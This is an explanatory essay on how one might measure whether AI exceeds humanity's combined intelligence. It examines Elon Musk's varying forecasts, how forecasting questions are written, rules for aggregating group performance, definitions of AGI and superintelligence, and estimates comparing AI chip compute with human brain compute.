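# How to measure whether AI exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity

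## The claim and the conditions for settling it

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed the combined intelligence of humanity goes further than the more familiar prediction that AI will outdo any individual person. It overlaps with the idea of superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human performance across nearly all tasks, although authors differ on whether the comparison is with individuals or large groups. There is no agreed way to measure this, but several measures are relevant: counts of computing power, intelligence tests for groups, forecasting contests between AI and human crowds, benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) built from paid work, national economic statistics, and records of the problems that institutions have solved. These measure different things, so the choice among them depends on what the person making the claim meant.

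The best-documented case is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. Since 2024 he has put a date on the claim at least four times, with different wording each time.

### What Musk predicted

On 8 April 2024 Musk gave an interview on X to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprints the passage in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), and DailyAI has nearly the same words. Musk said that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing at least tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. From that growth he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years, so by the spring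 of 2029. "Compute" means computing power, but other outlets reported the second forecast as one about ability. In The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024), the "capabilities" of AI will exceed those of all humans, and in Morris's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024), AI will become smarter than every human on earth.

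At an investment summit in Riyadh that October, Musk did speak about ability. Fortune (2024) quotes him as expecting AI to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and to "do what all humans can do combined" probably three years after that. His forecast puts the second milestone between late 2028 and late 2029.

The version of the claim that Musk made at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos doesn't mention hardware. According to the Forum's transcript, he said that by 2030 or 2031 "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively". PPC Land (2026) dates the session to 22 January 2026. He now expected AI to pass any single human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Six months later, the editor of The Economist interviewed him. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the magazine recorded the interview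 on a Monday and published it on Thursday 23 July. The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) words the claim as "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years".

### Hardware, ability and a total

It is easy to hear these as one prediction that Musk keeps repeating. They are at least three, and each would need different evidence.

The April 2024 claim is about a quantity of hardware. To check it, someone would add up the computing power of the world's AI chips and compare the total with an estimate for all human brains, though that calculation has its own problems. The word "sentient" adds another difficulty, because sentience is the capacity to feel and there is no accepted test for it in a machine. The AI side of the comparison might be zero if Musk meant the word seriously, while the claim comes down to counting chips if he meant it loosely.

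The Davos claim is about ability. On the natural reading, being collectively smarter than a group means outperforming its members when they work together, with their division of labour, libraries and institutions. The number of chips does not settle whether an AI system can do this, since a modest number could in principle be enough and an enormous number could still fall short.

Musk's claim to The Economist is about total intelligence, but intelligence has no unit in ordinary use that can be added across people. An IQ score, for instance, shows where a person stands relative to others, with 100 as the average, so two people with scores of 100 do not amount to one person with a score of 200. A sum would also leave out the effects of organisation. Eight billion people who never spoke to one another would have the same sum as if they were organised into universities and firms, but their collective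 ability would be far lower.

The choice of wording matters unless hardware is a fair stand-in for ability, in which case measures based on the different wordings would rise and fall together. Musk implied that it is when he said, in the same interview, that digital intelligence comes down to how many chips one has and how much electricity to run them. But this is a theory about AI that a measurement ought to be able to test. Musk himself gave a reason to doubt it when he remarked that Chinese companies were doing very well with relatively little compute. He had also credited software breakthroughs, alongside hardware, for the pace of progress in 2024.

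Because Musk has not kept his wording fixed, nobody can show that his forecast about humanity as a whole has slipped. Marcus accuses him of quietly pushing his dates back, which is easy to document for the forecast about a single human, where the end of 2025 became the end of 2026 or 2027. The date for humanity as a whole has moved from 2029 to about 2031, but Musk could answer that the 2029 date was for a statement about compute, that it still stands, and that his later statements are about something else.

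The argument continues even after a deadline has passed. Marcus counts the 2025 forecast as a failure, and Musk more or less conceded the point by giving a new date at Davos. In September 2026 Marcus was still listing things that smart people can usually do and machines struggle with, such as not making things up. Musk had posted in July that "We are in the Singularity", the supposed point after which AI drives change too fast for people to predict. In November Musk announced that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic in *Welcome to the Singularity*. The two men were looking at much the same AI systems but had not agreed on a rule for deciding who was right. Marcus writes that he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no response.

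### Forecasting questions and the clairvoyant test

A forecasting question supplies such a rule. It has a closing date, a fixed set of possible answers, and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. Websites such as Metaculus collect people's probabilities on these questions and score them afterwards. One common score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who said 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many questions, because events with a 30% chance often happen. The claim "smarter than all of humanity collectively" cannot be scored this way because it does not resolve to a 1 or a 0.

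The phrase lacks an operational definition, a statement of which observations or procedures decide whether a term applies. One way to check whether a question has one is to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, including what every instrument will read, what every document will contain, and what every machine and person will do, but who can't guess what people mean. The question passes if she could answer it without first asking what its words mean. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis (the study of how to choose under uncertainty), called this the clarity test. In *Decision Analysis* (1988) he gave its purpose as making sure that "we know what we are talking about", whatever we then say about it.

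Someone who could see everything that all AI systems and people will have done by the end of 2031 still couldn't judge the Davos forecast without knowing what it means. They would have to ask whether "AI" means one model or all of them together, whether "humanity collectively" may use computers (or AI), which tasks the two sides are compared on, and by how much one has to win.

Much simpler questions are also hard to settle when their terms are vague. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will "expand to London". A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they might come months apart. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recalls a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell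 a dish made mainly from cultured meat for under $100. The bet specified a date, a price and a product, but as the date approached it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the two needed an arbiter. A question about whether AI is "smarter" than humanity will be even harder to settle. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as its example of a term with too many meanings to forecast.

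Some forecasters think that people can try too hard to make a question's wording precise. A contributor to the discussion in *Systematizing epistemics* holds that some ambiguity is inevitable and that the intent behind the question should then guide the answer. That is sensible for the restaurant bet, because both bettors had roughly the same idea of success, but it helps much less with Musk's forecasts, because nobody can determine what he intended.

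### Six things to check

For claims about AI and humanity, the clairvoyant's queries and some more worldly concerns come down to six requirements.

1. A named AI system. The question should fix which system counts, or a rule for choosing it, along with how much computing it may use and how much help people may give it.
2. A named comparator, meaning the people on the other side, with their number, tools, time and organisation. By 2031 "all of humanity" will be using AI for a great deal of its thinking, so the question has to state whether that is allowed.
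3. A task set. Musk made half of this repair himself on 31 August 2026, when he predicted superhuman performance at "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)". That rules out plumbing. It still leaves "anything", which is not a list that anyone could work through.
4. A threshold: how much better, on how many of the tasks, by what day. Musk told The Economist "around" five years. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, the written article, this became "within" five years. The article's version expires in July 2031, while Musk's own could limp on into 2032 or 2033.
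5. A data source that will still exist. The clairvoyant can do without one, but human judges need somebody to publish the result. Tests of AI tend to fall out of use once the best systems score near the maximum, a state known as saturation, so a five-year question that rests on today's benchmark may reach its closing date with nobody running the benchmark any more.
6. Resistance to gaming. A developer can train a system on the very problems in the test, and a person with a stake in the answer can pick tasks that favour one side. Marcus thinks that Musk's forecasts err in whichever direction lifts his share prices. One need not accept that motive to want the tasks and the marking out of the hands of anyone who gains from the result.

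"By the end of 2031, AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively" fails all six. Here is a version that passes, built around an imaginary contest with arbitrary numbers:

> In a contest of 100 new engineering problems held between July and September 2031, will an AI system solve at least 20 more problems than a team of 1,000 professional engineers? The foundation running the contest names the system on 1 June, and its developer may not alter it after that. The system works without human help, on a computing budget equal to the team's wages. The engineers organise themselves as they like and may use any software released before 2020. Outside specialists write the problems in June and keep them secret until the contest starts. A program checks every answer, and the specialists publish it afterwards. The foundation already holds the money for the contest and will deposit the results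 in two public archives by 31 December 2031. If no contest takes place, the question is void.

The clairvoyant could answer this at once. So could a patient clerk in January 2032.

### Right answers to the wrong question

The repair narrowed Musk's claim from everything eight billion people can do to a contest involving a thousand engineers and a hundred problems. Whether we could conclude anything about humanity from a victory there depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. A bathroom scale, for example, gives precise and repeatable readings but would be a poor test of health.

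Metaculus guards against one form of this mistake. Its *Question Approval Checklist* tells reviewers to check that a headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the resolution criteria, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* also require the title to match the conditions. "Will AI surpass humanity by 2031?" would be a bad headline for the engineering contest, even if the resolution criteria were carefully written. Matching the headline to the criteria makes it accurate but does not broaden a narrow test.

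A question can produce a false positive, resolving yes although the thing people cared about has not happened, or a false negative, resolving no although it has. Parallel Forecast includes spurious resolutions and trivial pathways among the standard failures of question writing, and both can produce false positives. In the contest, the AI system might win because a thousand strangers could not organise themselves in three months, or because problems with machine-checkable answers suit machines. False negatives occur in questions about legislation when they name a bill by number and the legislature then passes the same text as part of a different bill. In the contest, the foundation might pick a publicly available system while a much stronger one remained unreleased in a laboratory, or AI might already have surpassed every human institution in medicine and mathematics and still lose at engineering.

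Reducing the risk of a false positive usually raises the risk of a false negative, and vice versa. Testing more fields and requiring a wider winning margin would make a lucky yes less likely, but would also delay the yes if AI really had pulled ahead. Someone judging Musk's record as a forecaster should probably worry more about a false positive, while a government that wanted an early warning would have more to fear from a false negative.

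## What "all of humanity" can mean in a comparison

The imaginary contest specified 1,000 engineers instead of "all of humanity". A comparison with all of humanity needs a rule for combining the performances of eight billion people into a single performance that an AI system could beat. This is called an aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can decide the result before any testing.

### Four aggregation rules

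The simplest rule is to add up what everyone produces. It suits countable output, such as pages translated or parcels sorted, and by this rule machines passed humanity at some tasks long ago. If everyone alive multiplied pairs of ten-digit numbers by hand, taking five minutes each, they would finish about 27 million multiplications a second, while an ordinary laptop does billions. Nobody concludes that the laptop is smarter than humanity, because a sum measures volume. If a billion people each prove an easy theorem, the total is a billion easy proofs, which may not help at all with proving a hard one.

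Another rule compares AI with the best individual, which in chess means the world champion. When there are several tasks, AI can be compared with either one person who is good at all of them or a different champion for each. Separate champions are much harder to beat, since no one person is the best living chess player, surgeon and songwriter.

One could also let everybody attempt a problem alone and count the group as successful if anyone succeeds. This gives some credit for the group's size but ignores cooperation. A coordinated group divides the work, shares partial results and corrects its members' mistakes, which is how people develop vaccines and build airliners. It can do things that no member could do alone in any number of attempts. It can also do worse than its best member if the others outvote her. Psychologists have devised tests of how well real groups perform.

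### A million people try one problem

Suppose that each person who tries a certain problem has a one-in-a-million chance of solving it. One person fails with probability 0.999999, and the chance that everyone in a group fails is that number multiplied by itself once for each member. If p is the individual's chance and N the number of people, the group therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

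If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one person in a group solves it is about 63% for a million people and about 99% for five million. An AI system that solves such problems 90% of the time outperforms the smaller group but not the larger one, and matches a group of about 2.3 million. The result depends on the size of the group, since the AI is 900,000 times as likely to succeed as any individual in both comparisons.

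A fair comparison should also allow the AI more than one attempt. If its failures are independent, two attempts give it a 99% chance of success and three give it 99.9%, which is better than the five million people manage. A claim that AI beats a crowd should therefore state how many attempts each side had.

All of this assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a million people each give an answer, and on average one is right. If nobody can tell which, choosing at random brings the group's chance back down to one in a million, and voting doesn't help because the correct answer gets only one vote. Even a checker that wrongly accepts just one bad answer in a thousand would leave about 1,000 bad answers alongside the right one. Without a way of checking, the AI's single answer, right 90% of the time, beats a crowd of any size. The rule therefore favours crowds in mathematics,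 where a computer can check a formal proof, and makes little sense for economic policy, where people still disagree about the right answer decades later.

The formula also assumes that people fail for unrelated reasons. If the million belong to 1,000 schools of thought and everyone within a school thinks alike, there are only 1,000 independent attempts, and the group's chance drops to about 0.1%. "One in a million" is also ambiguous. It could mean that anyone might find the answer by luck, or that only one person in a million has the talent to solve the problem. A random million succeeds 63% of the time either way. But if the same people all try again, their chance of having solved it rises to 86% if success depends on luck and stays at 63% if it depends on talent.

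Coordination can matter far more than numbers. Suppose a problem has three parts, and one person in a thousand can do each part, independently of the others. Only one person in a billion can do all three, so a million people working alone have about a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. If they share partial results, about 1,000 people can do each part, and the group is practically certain to succeed, provided that someone recognises the good parts and fits them together. An AI system could therefore easily outperform a million people working alone and still do worse than the same people working together in a well-run institute.

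### Definitions that compare AI with individuals

Most of the best-known definitions of superintelligence compare it with the best individual human. Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This most naturally means the best brains in each field, and the definition doesn't address what those brains could do together.

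In Bostrom's notion of collective superintelligence, "collective" describes the superintelligence itself. It consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, in the wording given on the EA Forum, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The smaller intellects could be people, so a sufficiently improved humanity might qualify. The threshold depends on whether a corporation or the whole species counts as a "cognitive system". If the species counts, the definition sets a higher threshold than Musk's forecast, because the new system must vastly outstrip humanity.

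*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a scale for comparing AI systems with individual people. The scale starts with "Emerging" systems, which match or slightly beat an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" systems at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" systems at least the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform 100% of humans. A superhuman system that is also general, meaning that it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

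A scale of this kind ranks AI against percentiles of individual people, so it stops at the best individual and has no place for groups such as corporations. An AI system that was slightly better than every living aircraft engineer would get the same grade as one that could outdo the whole of Boeing. The difference shows even with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman at this one task because it does better than the world's top scientists. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment. It is vastly faster than those laboratories combined, though researchers still turn to experiments when they need to know whether a prediction is right.

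Outperforming 100% of humans is also hard to establish. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI system and a large sample of adults the same tests of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people that the AI outperforms on each. The paper considers requiring the AI to match the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million talent, so an AI that beats everyone in the sample may still be far behind the best person alive. Most mental work also lacks the rankings and tournaments that identify the best chess players.

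The two DeepMind proposals also compare AI with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent, whereas Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing leaves out people who are not fluent in English. The choice of group can change the result, since an AI could be at the 99th percentile of the public in organic chemistry but below the median chemist. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well various definitions could settle disputes about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human" an ill-defined class because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Specifying the sample answers this objection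 for any one test, but the result then holds only for people like those in the sample.

Breadth is less settled than depth. Morris and colleagues require a given level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but don't specify which tasks or what share an AI must master. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised the framework for treating a system as either narrow or general, and prefer five levels of breadth. Such levels would be useful here because the most obvious advantage of eight billion people over one person is that together they can do many more things.

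### A score for any agent

A mathematical definition does without percentiles altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment, which might be a game, a puzzle or a job, responds with new observations and with rewards. Since the definition doesn't care what happens inside the agent, one could in principle apply it to an entire organisation that settles on one action at a time. The score is

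Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. Perfect performance in the 5-bit environment therefore adds about 33,000 times as much to the sum as perfect performance in the 20-bit one.

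Under this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have brought rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, when an intelligence test question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58. Their weighting gives higher scores to agents that, on average, make the simple guess.

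The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious basis for believing that a simpler environment is more likely to be the true one, and they point out that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature and society. The arguments for simplicity in machine learning concern how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data, and they don't require the truth to be simple.

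Dominitz and Manski also complain that "simplicity" is vague. This is less convincing, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a programming language. But changing the language can shift an environment's complexity, and a shift of 20 bits changes its weight a millionfold. Their point about likelihood is harder to answer. With infinitely many environments, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, but they don't have to halve with every extra bit of complexity.

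The weighting gives most of the weight to the simplest environments, where one competent person can probably do about as well as a million people. Large organisations do better on long, complicated problems such as developing a vaccine, but these get almost no weight. One person might therefore score almost as high as the whole species, and an AI system could exceed humanity just by spotting simple patterns a little sooner.

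Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The definition has mainly served as theoretical background. Legg, Hutter and their co-authors used it that way in 2026 when they set a threshold for superintelligence that does involve groups.

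### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report that Google DeepMind researchers posted in June, treats intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two rough regions. It places AGI at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and requires ASI to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report sets the bar this high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

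Their aggregation rule, given in a footnote, defines a collective's performance as the best that a large and well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the optimal size. This prevents an AI from winning merely because the humans coordinated poorly. If one mathematician working alone would do better than 10,000 working together, the AI has to beat the one mathematician.

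One proposed minimum is that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" (textbooks, for example) available in 2010. A group of that size is roughly as large as a specialised research field or a large corporation. The AI should also need less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With 30,000 experts, the AI would have about a year to outperform 300,000 person-years of work.

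This definition describes the comparator in more detail than any other here, giving the number of people, their skill, their tools, their time and how well they work together. It is also demanding, because real organisations of that size are rarely well coordinated, and hardly any devote a decade to one problem. But it lacks most of the other requirements for a forecasting question. The report doesn't list the tasks or say how large the AI's margin has to be, and it states a preference for a coarse characterisation over a sharp definition. The size of the group also varies. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a looser statement of the same bar, with "(thousands of) human experts" who work for "years". If that means 2,000 people for two years, 30,000 people working for ten years would do 75 times as much work.

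The experts in this comparison may come from anywhere in the world, but they are a tiny fraction of humanity, and they work on one problem while humanity works on many at once. Suppose the world had six million researchers and split them into 200 teams of 30,000. In ten years they might solve 200 problems. An AI that is ten times as fast as one team, but can work on only one problem at a time, would solve ten. It would be far better than any single team but would get much less done than all of them together. Twenty copies of the AI would match the teams' total, so a system that meets the standard of Genewein and colleagues exceeds humanity's total output only if there is enough computing power to run enough copies.

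Nobody can run the comparison, although one could try to extrapolate towards it from the length of the tasks that AI systems complete today. In the essay *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) sees the study of what lies beyond AGI moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. The ten-year bar is still closer to speculation, mainly because of the date attached to it.

### People who use AI are also humanity

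If a comparison doesn't specify a date, the human standard keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues note that better technology and education make people more capable. In the extreme case they describe, people could always match an ASI by first building one and then giving it the problem.

If people may use the AI system being tested, they can submit its answer as their own, so they should never do worse than tie. The claim that AI exceeds humanity would then be false however capable the AI was. If people may use no tools at all, a pocket calculator already exceeds humanity at arithmetic. A forecaster has to choose a rule between these extremes, and that choice can matter more than any progress in AI.

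Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a test may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids is little help in judging whether the car is safe enough, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to work under the same conditions, including the same access to external tools. They admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because an AI model's score depends on the software built around it, which is like a person becoming more intelligent when given a calculator.

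Genewein and colleagues freeze technology at its 2010 level so that the target doesn't move as people's tools improve. Their experts have computers, the internet and a vast scientific literature, but no modern language models. The researchers judge that ten years would be too short for the experts to build an ASI first.

The drawback is that nobody can recruit 30,000 experts who know nothing discovered since 2010, because today's experts can't unlearn it. Evaluators would have to estimate what such a group might have achieved, by judgement or from the records of past institutions, and two honest evaluators could easily reach different conclusions. The clairvoyant couldn't settle the question either, because she knows everything that will happen but not what would have happened if such a group had existed.

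Freezing the people's knowledge also gives the AI an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. If the problem were to find a convenient way of editing genes, the experts of 2010 would have to invent one, whereas an AI trained on recent text would have read about CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists published in 2012. Choosing a problem that is still unsolved makes this advantage harder to see but doesn't remove it, because the AI would still start with everything that people have learned since 2010, some of it with the help of AI. Part of the AI's apparent lead over humanity would therefore come from human work done after 2010.

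A compromise is to use real people and freeze only their tools, as the imaginary engineering contest did by allowing no software released after 2019. These people can be paid to take part, and they have access to the same recent science as the AI. But engineers who are used to working with AI may work less well without it, and as more of them train with AI, the comparison will become a worse measure of what people could do before AI. Letting people use any AI more than a year old would avoid this problem, but the comparison would then mostly measure how much AI had improved in a year.

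Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" test, which doesn't require a fixed date. An AI system is an ASI under this definition if adding a large group of humans leaves its performance virtually unchanged. The humans may use any tools they like, including the AI itself.

The paper does not adopt this definition, for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than the paper's main definition, possibly much higher, because people might use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the range of superintelligence. In chess, for example, a person and a program together could still beat a program alone for some years after programs could beat any grandmaster. Second, the name invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to use the AI to produce things that they find useful and worthwhile, and in that sense they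 would be far from obsolete.

The test has a further weakness when applied to single tasks. Human help can't improve a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, or one facing a problem that neither it nor any human can solve, so both would pass. The tasks therefore have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, but not impossible. Within that range, the test has one great advantage over a comparison with the experts of 2010, because both sides exist and could compete.

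## Adding up computing power

Musk's 2024 wording about "sentient compute" is the easiest version of the claim to check with published numbers. It requires only two totals, one for chips and one for brains, though the total for brains is much harder to estimate.

### What a brain is worth in operations

Engineers often give a processor's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One such operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, so one can only estimate how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) considered four methods of making this estimate and consulted more than 30 experts.

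The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to imitate the brain's machinery. A rough estimate starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, imitating the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds it plausible that computing power in this range is enough.

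The functional method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because neuroscientists don't know everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

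The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, matching the brain would take at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he doubts that the true requirement is higher. He also mentions a communication method, based on the amount of information moving around the brain, but he had not vetted its estimates.

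Joe Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough computing power to match the human brain, and he sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He also warns that the science is far from settled.

It is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough to do what a brain does than to show that less would not be, since a clever program might do the same work in a different way. Carlsmith therefore says that 10^15 is not *the* FLOP/s equivalent of a brain. Multiplying 10^15 FLOP/s by the world's population gives a hardware budget for eight billion human-level minds, assuming that somebody has the right software.

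### Counting the chips

No official register of AI chips exists, so the research group Epoch AI estimates the total from sales. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch AI divides Nvidia's and AMD's AI chip revenue by estimated prices, and works out Google's purchases from the accounts of its supplier, Broadcom. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

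Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion uses each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are calculations on low-precision numbers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 of these a second.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large data centres in July 2026, with the combined capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a newer world total of 44 million, though this may be too high because the count includes sites still under construction. If the January figure had grown at the recent pace, it would have reached only about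 25 million by July.

With the larger figure, the comparison looks like this:

- Humanity: 8 × 10^9 people × 10^15 FLOP/s per person = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s
- AI chips: 44 × 10^6 H100 equivalents × 2 × 10^15 operations per second each = 8.8 × 10^22 operations per second
- Ratio: 8 × 10^24 ÷ 8.8 × 10^22 ≈ 91

On these numbers, the world's AI chips have about 1% of humanity's computing power. That equals the computing power of 88 million brains, slightly more than the population of Germany. Matching all of humanity would take four billion H100 equivalents, or one for every two people.

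The two sides aren't measured in quite the same units, because 8-bit operations are less precise than the ones FLOP/s usually refers to. Chips typically perform half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long, so counting in 16-bit operations would double the gap to a factor of about 180.

### The crossing date

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock doubles every nine months as well, the wait in years is

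0.75 × log2(humanity's total ÷ the chips' total)

Closing a 91-fold gap takes 6.5 doublings, or 4.9 years, so the lines cross in mid-2031. Raising or lowering the brain estimate by a factor of ten moves the crossing later or earlier by 3.3 doublings, or about two and a half years.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Humanity's total (FLOP/s) | Brains matched by the chips of July 2026 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
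| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 8.8 billion | mid-2026 |
| 10^14 | 8 × 10^23 | 880 million | late 2028 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 88 million | mid-2031 |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^25 | 8.8 million | late 2033 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 880,000 | mid-2036 |
| 10^21 | 8 × 10^30 | 88 | 2046 |

Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match a human brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Within that range, AI hardware may have passed humanity's combined computing power last summer, or it may do so as late as 2036. Musk's deadline of spring 2029 would hold if matching a brain takes no more than about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is well inside the range.

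The uncertainty about chips is small by comparison. Epoch AI gives most of its estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, which moves the crossing five months earlier or later. Starting from 25 million H100 equivalents instead of 44 million delays the crossing by seven months, and counting 16-bit operations delays it by nine.

The growth rate is a bigger worry, because the calculation takes the nine-month doubling time for sales and applies it to the stock, meaning everything sold so far. This is exact only if sales have always grown at the same rate, but they grew about sixfold in 2023. The stock has therefore been growing somewhat faster than sales, though its growth is slowing towards the rate for sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity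 grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, which is close to the assumed rate.

Nobody knows whether sales can keep growing this fast until 2031. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, the central crossing date would move to 2036. If sales levelled off at around 27 million H100 equivalents a year, reaching four billion would take nearly 150 years, and the early chips would wear out long before then.

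Electricity supply is one reason to doubt the mid-2031 date. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone. Four billion H100s would therefore need about 5.6 terawatts, compared with 0.16 terawatts for eight billion human brains. All the world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but their efficiency would have to improve several times over for the date to be realistic.

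### Easy to resolve, hard to interpret

A forecasting question about this is simple to write: "Will Epoch AI's database show at least four billion H100 equivalents sold by 31 December 2031?" A clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. Inflating the total would be expensive for a developer, who would have to buy real chips.

The four billion figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that the question's author has to choose in advance, and no measurement due by 2031 is likely to show whether the choice was right. An enthusiast could cite Carlsmith for 10^13 and a sceptic for 10^17, and their questions would resolve ten years apart.

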